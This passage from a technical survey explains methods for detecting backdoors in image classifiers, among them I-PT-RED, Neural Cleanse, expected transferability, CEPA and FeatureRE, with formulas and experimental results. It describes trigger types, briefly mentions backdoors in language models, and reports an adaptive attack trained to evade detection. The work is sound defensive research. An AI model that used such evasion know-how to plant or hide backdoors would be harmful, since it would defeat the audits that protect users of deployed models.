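The polynomial has no constant term, so it equals zero where $d_\tau + d_0 = 0$. $d_0$ is therefore how far the curve must be extended to the left of zero for the share of misclassified images to reach zero. Suppose the cat-to-dog share rises linearly from 0.2 at a norm of zero to 0.8 at a norm of 0.6. The line reaches zero at $-0.2$, so $d_0$ is 0.2, the corrected norm is 0.8, and the reciprocal drops from 1.67 to 1.25. Pairs with no confusion at a norm of zero need no correction.

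On 25 classifiers with the four-pixel trigger, this correction raised the number of detected attacks from 23 to 24 at a threshold of 0.05, and from 21 to 24 at 0.01. There were no false alarms to prevent, so it presumably helped by removing large reciprocals that had stretched the tail of the null distribution. The experiments used order $M=3$, and orders 2, 4 and 5 gave similar results. The correction cannot help when two classes are very similar but the network rarely confuses them. The smallest perturbation between them could be as small as for a backdoor, and Xiang and colleagues leave this problem to later work.

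### The median absolute deviation

Neural Cleanse, which has one mask per class, uses a simpler outlier test. Wang and colleagues take the median of the mask sizes and calculate each size's distance from it. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class is its distance divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes are normally distributed. A class is suspect if its mask size is below the median and its index is above 2.

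Suppose the ten masks of a network have sizes 20, 60, 72, 75, 80, 84, 88, 90, 95 and 101. The median is 82, and the MAD is 9. The smallest mask has an index of $62/(1.4826\times 9) = 4.6$, so its class is a suspect. The next smallest has an index of 1.6 and passes. Because the center and the spread are both medians, the size of an outlier hardly affects either value. The test can therefore tolerate several outliers as long as most classes are clean, which Wang and colleagues assume.

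A drawback of the limit of 2 is that it stays the same however many classes the auditor examines. A normally distributed value is more than two standard deviations below the centre about 2.3% of the time, so among ten clean classes, at least one would be that low about 21% of the time. Real mask sizes need not be normally distributed, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, all six clean models had an index below 2 and all six backdoored models had one above 3. But in their backdoored model for recognising 1,283 faces, the test flagged 23 clean classes along with the true target, not far from the 29 that a normal distribution would predict. They consider these false positives tolerable because the flagged classes are unusually vulnerable.

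A test with one statistic per class also has less data for estimating what is normal. With ten classes, it has nine clean masks, compared with at least 81 clean pairs in the pairwise method.

### The original experiment

Xiang and colleagues compared the two methods in 2020 on 100 classifiers for CIFAR-10. All were ResNet-20 networks, a small design common in research, which they trained for 200 passes over the data. The classifiers formed four groups of 25:

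- The first had the four-pixel trigger described earlier, with automobiles as the only source class.
- The second had the faint chessboard trigger, also with automobiles as the only source class.
- The third had the same kind of chessboard, but with 100 poisoned images from each of the nine classes other than the target.
- The fourth was clean.

The triggers had the smallest norms that gave a high attack success rate (over 97% on average in each group) without noticeably reducing accuracy. Both detectors received 100 clean images per class and had to reach a misclassification share of $\pi = 0.8$. I-PT-RED used the threshold $\theta = 0.05$, and Neural Cleanse used an anomaly index of 2. For the clean group, the table shows the share of classifiers that passed as clean.

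| Group | I-PT-RED | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Chessboard, one source class | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

For a detection to count, I-PT-RED had to name a correct pair of source and target classes, while Neural Cleanse had to name only the target. Neural Cleanse detected every attack with nine source classes, which fit its assumption that every class except the target is a source, but it did poorly on attacks with one. No threshold on the anomaly index could separate the clean classifiers from those with a single-source chessboard trigger, because their indices overlapped too much.

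The comparison nevertheless favored I-PT-RED, because the attacks met all of its assumptions, while Neural Cleanse was designed for visible patches. I-PT-RED also raised no false alarms on 25 clean classifiers, but with so small a sample its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 11%. When Yang and colleagues tested the method again in 2025, it was correct in only 62% of trials on clean CIFAR-10 models.

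All 25 clean classifiers also came from the same training recipe, which can make a false-alarm rate look better than it is. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates this with a different kind of detector, which examines the weights of fine-tuned language models and takes its threshold from the highest score among clean ones. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above that threshold. I-PT-RED fits its null to the network under examination, so it can partly adapt to a different recipe, but the experiment did not test whether it does.

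The results depended little on the auditor's choice of the threshold $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.01$, I-PT-RED detected 21 of the 25 four-pixel attacks instead of 23, and with $\theta = 0.2$ it detected 24. Results for the other groups did not change. A threshold of 0.2 should cause five false alarms among 25 clean networks, but there were none. The clean networks' reciprocals had fewer values in the right tail than the fitted Gamma distribution predicted, so their p-values averaged 0.59 instead of 0.5, which made the test more cautious in this case.

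Results from one backdoored classifier show why the method is insensitive to $\pi$. Xiang and colleagues plotted the share of misclassified images against the size of the vector for all 90 searches in that classifier. The curve for the backdoored pair was clearly separate from all the others, so stopping the search at any share over a wide range, up to 0.9, would have found the same outlier.

### Collateral damage and the source class

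I-PT-RED failed to identify a correct source-target pair in two of the 25 classifiers with a single-source chessboard trigger. It detected both attacks and identified the right target, but a wrong source. Collateral damage, the trigger's unintended effect on other classes, caused these errors.

To measure this, Xiang and colleagues took each classifier that had a single source class and added its true trigger to 1,000 test images from each of the other eight classes. This gave 200 misclassification rates for each type of trigger. Many were high, meaning that the classifier labeled most of a class's images as trucks. Training does not teach the network to ignore the trigger on images that resemble automobiles.

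For a class with a high collateral damage rate, the smallest perturbation that leads to the target is about as small as for the true source, so which of the two is smaller can be a matter of chance. Every wrong source that the method named had a rate above 88.4%. An auditor who finds several small perturbations leading to the same target therefore cannot easily tell whether the attacker chose one source or several. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues name just one source-target pair, and they suggest that a cautious auditor report only the target class.

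Collateral damage is also a practical reason to exclude all $K-1$ reciprocals for the target class from the null, even if the attacker probably used one source class. If only the largest were excluded, the others for that target would stay in the null and make the largest look ordinary. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) makes the same point about networks that classify three-dimensional shapes.

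If the trigger worked only on the chosen sources, the auditor could identify all of them from the next-largest reciprocals. An attacker can limit the trigger in this way by using the correctly labelled poisoned images described earlier, but Yang and colleagues found that such attacks are harder to detect.

### Other ways to form the null

The same researchers use another version of the test in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020). It treats each class $c$ in turn as the possible target and sets aside the $K-1$ reciprocals of pairs that lead to $c$, whatever their size. It fits a Gamma distribution $G_c$ to the rest and calculates

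$$p_c = 1-G_c(r_{c,\max})^{K-1},$$

where $r_{c,\max}$ is the largest reciprocal set aside. In a clean network, each of the $K$ p-values should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If they are independent, the probability that the smallest is no larger than the observed minimum $p_{\min}$ is $1-(1-p_{\min})^K$. Substituting the formula for $p_c$ turns this into $1-G_c(r_{c,\max})^{K(K-1)}$, the same expression as before. The two versions differ only in the null. Here, the auditor removes reciprocals by their class and not by their size, so there is no cut to correct for.

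*L-RED* produces one statistic per class, so it leaves out only the largest reciprocal, fits a Gamma distribution to the others and calculates $1-G(r_{\max})^K$. Wang and colleagues' *MM-BD* applies this type of test to the largest margin by which each class can exceed the others. In June 2026, *CSO-LLM* adapted the approach to language models, with a fixed threshold for cases where there are too few classes to fit a distribution.

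Having more than one target class causes a different problem. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis tested this in 2022 on ten sets of five classes from CIFAR-10. The original test detected all ten classifiers when each had one attack, but none when each had two. Five classes have 20 pairs, and the test sets aside the four largest reciprocals. Two attacks that each use all other classes as sources can produce eight abnormal pairs, so four of them can remain among the 16 values meant to represent an ordinary network. With two attacks, the MAD did little better, detecting two of the ten classifiers, because two abnormal statistics out of five distort the median.

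*UMD* (2023) detects attacks in which any number of source classes each have their own target class. It clusters the class pairs by how well their perturbations transfer, selects a suspicious group, and judges that group by the combined size of its estimated triggers. It was more accurate than the best earlier detectors by 17% on CIFAR-10, 4% on a set of German traffic signs and 8% on Imagenette, a small set of ImageNet classes.

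### Two classes and expected transferability

With two classes, setting aside $K-1=1$ reciprocal leaves the auditor with only one, which is not enough to define a distribution. Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem with expected transferability (ET), the score for single classes from the previous section.

For an image $x$, let $v^*(x)$ be the smallest perturbation that changes its label. A real search only comes close to this minimum, so the definition allows a small slack $\epsilon$ and considers every perturbation that changes the label of $x$ and has a norm of at most $\lVert v^*(x)\rVert_2+\epsilon$. An image $y$ from the same class belongs to the transferable set $\mathcal{T}_\epsilon(x)$ if at least one of these perturbations changes its label as well. For two images $X$ and $Y$ that the auditor draws independently from class $i$,

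$$\mathrm{ET}_i = P\big(Y\in\mathcal{T}_\epsilon(X)\big).$$

If $\mathrm{ET}_i$ is greater than one half, the auditor reports the other class as a backdoor's target.

A short calculation explains the choice of one half. The probability that $X$'s perturbations work on $Y$ is ET, and by symmetry so is the probability that $Y$'s work on $X$. The sum of these probabilities counts mutual transfer twice, so the probability of transfer in at least one direction is $2\,\mathrm{ET} - P_{\text{both}}$. This also equals $1-P_{\text{neither}}$, and rearranging gives the earlier formula for ET. ET is above one half exactly when mutual success is more common than mutual failure. Unlike a norm, ET doesn't depend on the units or resolution of the images.

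A further theorem shows that ET cannot stay above one half as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Transfer works in both directions only if the two images share a perturbation that is nearly minimal for each, so their minimal norms must differ by no more than $\epsilon$. This becomes less likely as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and $P_{\text{both}}$ approaches zero. Another theorem shows that ET equals 1 if a trigger works on every image and its norm is no greater than $\epsilon$, because the trigger then lies within the slack for all of them.

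The first of these results holds for any class, including one with a backdoor. A perfect search would therefore detect no backdoors, and the method needs a slack that is large compared with the perturbations of a backdoored class but small compared with those of a clean one. In the two-class linear example from the previous section, the source class leads by margins of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 on five images, and the weight difference has norm 5 in the clean network and 13 in the backdoored one. Without slack, the perturbation for each image works on every image with a smaller margin and on none with a larger margin. Each pair therefore transfers in exactly one direction, and ET is one half in both networks.

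With a slack of 0.1, each perturbation in the clean network can shift the score by an additional $0.1\times5=0.5$, which is not enough to reach the next margin, so ET remains at one half. In the backdoored network, the additional shift is $0.1\times13=1.3$. The perturbation for the margin of 2 now also works on the margin of 3, the one for 3 works on 4, and the one for 4 works on 5. Transfer is therefore mutual for three of the ten pairs of images, which raises ET to 0.65.

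A clean linear classifier lies at the threshold because its images all share the same best direction, which makes $P_{\text{neither}}$ zero. Deep networks have a larger margin because the best directions usually differ between images. Xiang and colleagues checked this on one clean classifier from each of six datasets, using 50 random pairs of images per classifier. For most pairs, the smallest perturbation that worked on both images was larger than either image's own minimum, as one would expect if neither minimum transfers. They also prove that one half is the upper limit for a simplified classifier with a curved boundary, but they don't prove it for clean deep networks in general.

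One search per image is not enough to estimate ET. An image's transferable set contains every other image on which at least one of the first image's near-minimal perturbations also works, and a single search finds only one such perturbation. The auditor therefore repeats the search for each image from new random starting points until four searches in a row add no other image to its set.

### Results on six datasets

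Xiang and colleagues built 145 two-class problems from six standard image collections and trained both clean and backdoored classifiers on them, using several network designs. In many of the backdoored classifiers, each class was the target of a separate attack. The auditor had 20 clean images per class. To detect patch triggers, the researchers replaced the additive search with the mask-based search of Neural Cleanse and kept the threshold of one half. The table shows how many classifiers they judged correctly, which for a backdoored classifier meant finding every target class.

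| Dataset | Additive triggers | Clean, additive search | Patch triggers | Clean, patch search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45/45 | 45/45 | 45/45 | 39/45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 19/20 |
| STL-10 | 16/20 | 20/20 | 19/20 | 20/20 |
| TinyImageNet | 17/20 | 20/20 | 19/20 | 16/20 |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 20/20 | 20/20 | not tested | 18/20 |
| MNIST (digits) | 20/20 | 20/20 | not tested | 19/20 |

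The additive search detected 136 of 145 backdoored classifiers and raised no false alarms. The patch search detected 103 of 105 but raised false alarms on 14 of 145 clean classifiers. An auditor who ran both searches to cover both kinds of trigger would therefore have wrongly rejected almost 10% of the clean classifiers.

Xiang and colleagues attribute many of the missed backdoors to the search. In one CIFAR-100 classifier that escaped detection, the recovered pattern had no visible connection to the trigger, so it did not transfer to other images. They suspect the false alarms come from ordinary features that fit into a small patch. If pasting such a feature onto one image makes it look like the other class, the same patch will probably work on other images.

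The sizes of the perturbations or masks would also have separated most target classes from clean ones, but each dataset would have needed its own threshold. Masks were generally larger for STL-10, whose images are 96 by 96 pixels, than for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32. An auditor without clean reference models could not have known where to set these thresholds.

ET needs few images. On the CIFAR-10 problems, two images per class were enough to detect about 80% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 10%. For MNIST, the researchers replaced the clean images with artificial ones, made by adjusting a nearly blank picture until the suspect network assigned it to the desired class with a probability above 0.9. With these images, ET detected the attacks for all but one target class.

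ET judges each class separately, so it also works when there are several target classes. For a network with more than two classes, the auditor treats all classes except the suspected target as one large class. On the ten sets of five CIFAR-10 classes where the original test failed, ET detected every classifier with one or two attacks and raised no false alarms. In a smaller test on the full CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 datasets, each classifier's highest ET across its classes was between 0.65 and 0.99 for nine classifiers with one to three attacks, and at most 0.27 for three clean ones.

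The computation required limits how many classes this can handle. With $K$ classes, $N$ clean images per class and at most $T$ steps per search, the total number of steps can grow in proportion to $K^3N^2T$. Testing a two-class network takes only a few minutes. When there are many classes, Xiang and colleagues reduce $N$ to one, as they did for CIFAR-100, or use images from only some of the classes.

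## Searching in the network's internal features

The searches described so far add a vector to the pixels of an image. They rely on the attacker's trigger being close to a fixed additive change, which the auditor cannot check beforehand. They also need inputs that gradient descent can adjust in small steps. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that a language model's discrete input rules out a gradient-based search, and that a trigger of $k$ tokens (words or pieces of words) has about $30{,}000^k$ candidates, or 27 trillion for three tokens.

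The network turns both images and text into arrays of real numbers, to which the auditor can add a vector. These arrays may also be much smaller than the input. Li and colleagues, who introduced CEPA (Consensus Embedded Perturbation for Agnostic detection) in a 2024 paper, give networks that process video as an example.

### How a varying change can become a constant one

Suppose an attacker's patch sets one pixel to white (1) and its neighbour to black (0), and the poisoned network has a unit that outputs $\max(0,\,a-b-0.7)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values of the first and second pixels. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so this unit almost always outputs zero unless the patch is present.

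| Pixels $(a, b)$ before | Change made by the patch | Unit before | Unit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.25) | (+0.80, −0.25) | 0 | 0.3 |
| (0.60, 0.50) | (+0.40, −0.50) | 0 | 0.3 |
| (0.90, 0.90) | (+0.10, −0.90) | 0 | 0.3 |

No single vector added to the pixels reproduces all three changes, but adding 0.3 to the unit has the same effect as the patch on every picture.

Li and colleagues expect something similar in real networks. A network that has learned a backdoor has to recognise the trigger on many different pictures, so some layer may respond to it in nearly the same way each time, even if the trigger is a patch or a warp. They treat this response as something added to the other features because later layers multiply features by weights and sum the results. This is a hypothesis about what training tends to produce, and it does not specify which layer the auditor should search.

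### One common vector in an early layer

The simpler method keeps the original search and changes only the place where the vector enters. Let $h(x)$ be the features that an internal layer computes from image $x$, and let $p(t\mid z)$ be the probability that the rest of the network gives class $t$ when it receives features $z$. For each pair of source class $s$ and target class $t$, Xiang and colleagues replace the original objective with

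$$J^{h}_{st}(v) = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s} p\big(t \mid h(x)+v\big).$$

The search and the statistical test otherwise work as before. The formula no longer clips the result, because internal features, unlike pixel values, have no fixed range.

Xiang and colleagues repeated the search on their 100 CIFAR-10 classifiers using the first convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the image and records how strongly each one responds at each position. The table gives the number of correct verdicts out of 25 in each group.

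| Group | Search on pixels | Search in the first convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 23 | 22 |
| Chessboard, one source class | 23 | 25 |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 25 | 25 |
| Clean | 25 | 25 |

The internal search avoided the pixel search's two errors on single-source chessboards, although a difference of two classifiers could be due to chance. All three attacks were additive, as the pixel search assumes, so these results show that the auditor loses little by searching internal features instead of pixels when that assumption holds.

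Xiang and colleagues then tried the multiplicative chessboard, which scales the chosen pixels by 1.02. A mid-grey pixel gains 0.01, a white one would gain 0.02 before clipping, and a black one does not change. The internal search found the correct source and target with a p-value of $2.0\times10^{-13}$. The backdoored pair was clearly an outlier, although the exact p-value means little because it depends on the extreme tail of a distribution fitted to 81 values.

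This success does not show that internal features are needed either, since the pixel search also works against multiplicative triggers. It probably works because the multiplicative chessboard brightens the same pixels in every picture by varying amounts, so a fixed additive chessboard approximates it well.

Xiang and colleagues report only one case, patch replacement, where the internal search succeeds and the pixel search fails. They leave the experiment to supplementary material, and the paper itself gives neither a detection rate nor a reason for the difference. Li and colleagues write that the earlier work investigated no non-additive mechanism except the multiplicative one, although Miller and Kesidis co-wrote both papers.

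The pixel search probably fails because a patch need not be faint. If a 3-by-3 patch changes each of its 27 colour values by 0.4, the change has an L2 norm of about 2.1, while ordinary pairs needed an average of 1.24 in one of the CIFAR-10 experiments. A smaller vector might also activate the backdoor, but it would have to work on many different backgrounds. Yang and colleagues, who add the vector to the pixels, later had the same difficulty. Their run of the method detected none of the 3-by-3 patches that worked on all source classes of CIFAR-10.

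The success of the internal search is harder to explain. Convolution is a linear operation, so if $W$ stands for the layer's filters, a patch $u$ with mask $m$ changes the layer's output by

$$W(m\odot u) - W(m\odot x).$$

The second term still depends on the picture. In the earlier example, the unit's threshold removed this dependence, but a convolution has no threshold until an activation function follows it. The first layer therefore does at most a small part of the processing that could turn a patch into a constant shift.

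Two other differences might help. The internal vector $v$ is not clipped, so it keeps its full strength where a pixel vector would lose some, in parts of the picture that are already very bright or dark. It can also produce combinations of features that no image would, since the first layer in the standard design of ResNet-20, the network used here, turns 3,072 pixel values into 16,384 features. But the searches for ordinary pairs have the same advantages, so it is unclear why the backdoored pair should benefit more. No published experiment in this line of work separates these explanations, for example by comparing several layers on the same patch attacks.

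A drawback of the additional freedom is that a vector in feature space is not a trigger that the auditor can look at or add to an image. Li and colleagues suggest tracing the vector back to the input with a tool such as Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a chosen signal in the network. This can indicate where a trigger is, but it does not reconstruct the trigger.

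### CEPA: different input changes with one internal effect

CEPA avoids this problem by changing only the inputs and observing what happens inside. Each clean image $x$ has its own change $\delta_x$, so the method can represent a patch or a warp as easily as an additive pattern. What the images must share is the resulting shift in their features. For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, Li and colleagues minimise

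$$\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\Big(-\log p_t(x+\delta_x)\;+\;\lambda\,\big\lVert h(x+\delta_x)-h(x)-\mu\big\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $p_t$ is the network's probability for class $t$, and the vector $\mu$ is the common shift. The first term pushes every image towards the target class. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises each image according to how far its own shift is from $\mu$.

Without the second term, the search would only compute an ordinary adversarial perturbation for each image, making it worthless as a test. In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) criticize trigger inversion in general on these grounds, writing that current methods give no assurance that a recovered trigger is more than an adversarial perturbation. CEPA addresses this by using the penalty to encourage agreement between images. The auditor then checks whether agreement is far easier to reach for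 one class than for the others.

The search alternates between the input changes and $\mu$:

1. Set every $\delta_x$ to zero.
2. With $\mu$ fixed, take a gradient step on each $\delta_x$, and clip $x+\delta_x$ to the range of valid pixel values.
3. With the input changes fixed, recompute $\mu$.
4. Adjust $\lambda$ if necessary, and return to step 2 unless the stopping rule applies.

Step 3 needs no search. If $\Delta_x = h(x+\delta_x)-h(x)$ is the shift for image $x$, the penalty's derivative with respect to $\mu$ is proportional to $\sum_x(\mu-\Delta_x)$. It is zero when

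$$\mu = \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\big(h(x+\delta_x)-h(x)\big),$$

which is simply the average shift. The penalty is therefore the variance of the shifts around their mean.

The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.01. When more than 90% of the images have been in the target class for five iterations in a row, the program multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.5 to force closer agreement. When the share has been below 90% for five iterations, it divides $\lambda$ by 1.5 so that the images can reach the target class first. Ten increases in a row would raise $\lambda$ to about 0.58. This schedule finds roughly how much agreement the images can reach while staying in the target class, so the auditor does not have to choose $\lambda$ in advance.

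Li and colleagues give two stopping rules. In their description of the method, the search ends as soon as enough images, say 90%, have moved to the target class. Stopping then keeps the input changes small without an explicit penalty, as in the original pixel search. In their experiments, the search ends once the average norm of the $\delta_x$ has not decreased for 50 iterations while more than 90% of the images remain in the target class. Only the second rule fits the schedule for $\lambda$. Under the first, the search would usually end before the share of images in the target class had stayed above 90% for five iterations, so $\lambda$ would never rise.

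When the attacker may have used all the other classes as sources, the auditor pools the clean images of those classes and runs one search per target. Li and colleagues tested this version.

### Why a backdoor should give a large, consistent shift

After the search, the auditor has a mean shift $\mu$ for each class or pair, and a spread $\sigma$ around it:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\lVert\Delta_x-\mu\rVert^2}.$$

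CEPA's main statistic is the ratio $\sigma/\lVert\mu\rVert$, which should be unusually small for a backdoor's target. Its second statistic is the norm $\lVert\mu\rVert$, which should be unusually large. The auditor can judge whether a value is unusual using either the median absolute deviation or an order-statistic p-value.

If the features of two images shift by $(5,1)$ and $(5,-1)$, the mean shift $\mu$ is $(5,0)$, the spread $\sigma$ is 1, and the ratio $\sigma/\lVert\mu\rVert$ is 0.2. If the shifts are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, the mean is $(1,0)$, the spread is 2, and the ratio is 2. The average squared length of the shifts is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2$, so the share of it common to all images is $1/(1+\text{ratio}^2)$. This share is 96% for the first pair and 20% for the second. For 90 images with equally long shifts at right angles to one another, the ratio would be $\sqrt{89}$, or about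 9.4. Doubling all features does not change the ratio, which helps when comparing layers with different scales.

In a clean network, different changes can move different images into the target class. One picture of a cat may need a change around the ears to be classified as a dog, and another a change in the fur, so their features need not shift in the same way. In a backdoored network, all the images can reach the target class through the backdoor that the attacker planted. The penalty favors this solution because the resulting feature shifts have almost no spread across images.

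The shift is expected to be large because the work on the detector *MM-BD* found that poisoned networks overfit to their triggers. Many networks use ReLU activation functions, which set negative values to zero but pass on positive values without an upper limit, so training can make the internal response to even a faint trigger very large.

The penalty probably widens this gap. It measures spread in absolute units, so when the shifts point in different directions for different images, shortening them all lowers the penalty. A clean class should therefore end up with a small $\mu$, while a backdoored class can have long shifts without raising the penalty.

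The simpler method looks for an unusually small vector in feature space, while CEPA looks for an unusually large one. The simpler method measures the smallest feature change that is enough to change the class. CEPA measures how strongly the features respond when the input changes, and nothing in its loss directly limits that response. The two criteria are compatible because a network that has overfitted to a trigger can respond to it with a much larger feature change than is needed to change the class.

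### Detection scores by layer

Li and colleagues tested CEPA on five ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, one clean and four with backdoors. All four attacks had the same target class and used the other nine as source classes. The triggers were a random 3-by-3 patch, a slight warp known as WaNet, a chessboard of strength 2/255, and a Hello Kitty picture blended in at 15%. The attacker poisoned 100 training images per source class, or 1.8% of the training set, for every trigger except the warp, which needed 900 per class to work well. The auditor had ten clean images per class, or 90 for each search.

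The table shows the anomaly index based on the median absolute deviation. The usual threshold is 2.

| Layer and statistic | Patch | Warp | Chessboard | Blend | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, $\lVert\mu\rVert$ | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
| Layer 5, $\sigma/\lVert\mu\rVert$ | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| Layer 13, $\lVert\mu\rVert$ | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
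| Layer 13, $\sigma/\lVert\mu\rVert$ | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

At layer 5, both statistics separate the backdoored networks from the clean one. For the norm of $\mu$, the lowest score among the backdoored networks is 7.11, while the clean network scores 0.50. The ratio separates them less clearly, with the blended trigger's score exceeding the threshold by only 0.25.

Detection is much less reliable at layer 13, where neither statistic detects the chessboard. With the ratio, the clean model scores 2.02, slightly above the threshold, and the blended backdoor scores 1.71, so no threshold could detect the blend without also flagging the clean model. Li and colleagues call the clean result "borderline" but also report no false positives.

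Li and colleagues suggest running CEPA on several layers with both statistics and reporting a backdoor if any score reaches 2. Their own clean network would fail this test. Two layers, two statistics and ten classes give 40 scores. If these were independent and normally distributed, at least one would reach 2 in the suspicious direction in about 60% of clean networks. The scores are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but the threshold should still rise with the number of layers.

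Their other suggestion, to use the layer with the smallest p-value, needs a correction for the number of layers, just as the earlier tests corrected for the number of classes. Li and colleagues argue that the layer is not really a setting the auditor must choose, because it can be selected automatically, but this is true only if the auditor corrects for the selection.

They also checked whether the input changes alone would reveal the backdoor. For each possible target, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the $\delta_x$ of different images. This did not identify the true target well for the patch, which alters each picture differently, or for the chessboard, which adds the same pattern to all of them. The agreement that CEPA relies on appeared in the features but not in the pixels. The input changes still moved over 90% of the auditor's images to the target in all four backdoored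 networks.

For CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues used a patch attack on a VGG-16 network, with two clean images per class. At layer 5, the scores were 28.44 for $\lVert\mu\rVert$ and 14.03 for the ratio. At layer 10, they were 0.52 and 0.51, so an auditor who searched only there would have missed the backdoor. The method did not flag a clean CIFAR-100 network.

In another experiment, the attacker controlled training and rewarded the network for spreading out the feature shifts caused by the trigger, to make them differ between images. The researchers had to poison half of the training data for this attack to work at all, and even then it succeeded only 75% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 83%. CEPA detected it with a score of 46.36. But the attacker spread the shifts in the penultimate layer, while CEPA searched layer 5, so the experiment does not show how well CEPA would perform if the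 attacker targeted the layer it searches.

### Which layer to search

Li and colleagues explain the differences between layers in general terms. Near the input, the network has not yet formed features that respond to the trigger as a unit. Near the output, the signal for the target class dominates, because any change that makes the network choose class $t$ must raise the score of class $t$, so images agree with one another whether or not there is a backdoor. They add that the choice of layer matters more in VGG-16, which has fewer and larger layers than a comparable ResNet.

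Other work suggests that later layers are better to search. FeatureRE, described below, splits the network at one layer and searches the features there. Its average accuracy on ResNet-18 rose steadily from 86.5% with a split at the ninth layer to 94.75% at the last convolutional layer. Yang and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the features of triggered images with those of clean images from the target class. For a chessboard trigger at layer 5, the similarity between the two groups was 0.40, the same as the similarity among the target class's own images. At layer 13 these values were 0.21 and 0.31, so the trigger was easier to distinguish, yet CEPA failed to find it there.

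The methods measure different things, which may account for the conflict. FeatureRE uses a mask to select a small part of the features, while CEPA calculates its mean and spread over the whole feature vector. If a faint trigger affects only a few features in a deep layer, the ordinary features of the target class can outweigh those few. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and an auditor who uses CEPA in practice has to try several layers.

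### What the CEPA experiments can support

The CEPA results come from very few networks. At layer 5, the method detected all five standard attacks, four on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100. At the 95% confidence level, however, five successes out of five are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55%. The false alarm rate is even less certain because only two clean networks were tested. Neither raised an alarm, but the true rate could be as high as 78%. Each attack was also tested on only one network, so the scores do not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

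The experiments show that one search can respond to four very different triggers, including a warp. This supports looking for agreement in the features, though the experiments don't establish the error rates.

The search is slow. On one graphics card, it took about two hours for a CIFAR-10 network (12 minutes per target class) and 40 hours for the CIFAR-100 network (24 minutes per class), while training the CIFAR-10 network took only 20 minutes. At the slower rate, searching the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would take almost 17 days, even without allowing for larger images. Li and colleagues expect that assessing several layers would add little computation, but the penalty uses the features of one layer, so each further layer would seem to need its own search.

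The method has later versions. In December 2025, Yang and colleagues cited it as *CEPA*, with Yang as first author. The abstract of *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025), a paper for a signal-processing workshop in Istanbul, closely matches that of the 2024 preprint and appears to describe the same detector. According to the 2025 abstract, the detector compared favourably with "an array of published defenses" against a variety of attacks, but the abstract gives no figures. Yang and colleagues did not include CEPA among the five existing detectors in their comparison, although all three of them had worked on it.

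### Learning a feature mask or an input transformation

Other methods also look for triggers that are not fixed pixel patterns, but they learn more complex objects than a common shift. Wang, Mei and colleagues introduced FeatureRE, the method most similar to CEPA, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022). They plotted the features of networks with six kinds of backdoor and found that triggered images had nearly the same values on a small set of important neurons, whatever else the image contained. They call the set of all feature vectors with those values a hyperplane.

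FeatureRE learns a function $F$ that turns a clean image into a triggered one, and a mask $m$ that marks the neurons involved. $F$ is a UNet, a type of neural network whose output is an image of the same size as its input. With $a$ for the features of a clean image and $B$ for the part of the network after the chosen layer, the method minimises

$$\ell\big(B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot \bar a),\,t\big), \qquad \bar a = \text{mean of } m\odot h(F(x)).$$

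The method overwrites the marked features with their average values from the transformed images and checks whether the network then chooses class $t$. $F(x)$ must stay close to $x$, the marked features must vary little across transformed images, and the mask must be small, by default at most 5% of the features.

The second limit serves the same purpose as CEPA's spread penalty, but FeatureRE requires the final feature values to agree across images, while CEPA requires the changes in the features to agree. FeatureRE also applies one function to every image, whereas CEPA gives each image its own change. FeatureRE's decision rule is simpler and doesn't compare classes. The auditor reports a backdoor if the reconstructed feature pattern sends more than 80% of images to some target.

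Relying on separate features is also a weakness. Wang and colleagues trained networks to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones, and detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The drawback for the attacker was that clean accuracy also fell, from 94% to 87%.

UNICORN moves the whole picture into another space instead of marking neurons. It learns one transformation $\phi$ that takes the image there and another, $\psi$, that brings it back, and then searches for a mask and pattern as Neural Cleanse does:

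$$x' = \psi\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot p\big).$$

A warp or a colour filter may look like a simple patch in a suitable space, but finding that space is difficult. Li and colleagues object that UNICORN needs two UNets for each target class, which the auditor must either obtain from a trustworthy source or train on clean data. For attacks with a single source class, it might need two for every pair of source and target classes, or 180 networks for ten classes. Yang and colleagues left UNICORN out of their tests on a 40-class image dataset because it took too long.

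BTI-DBF does away with the separate search for each target. It first divides the features into those that the network needs for correct answers and all the others. If $g(x)$ stands for the features before the final layer $f_L$, and $y$ for the true class, it looks for a mask $m$ that minimises

$$\ell\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),\,y\big) - \ell\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big).$$

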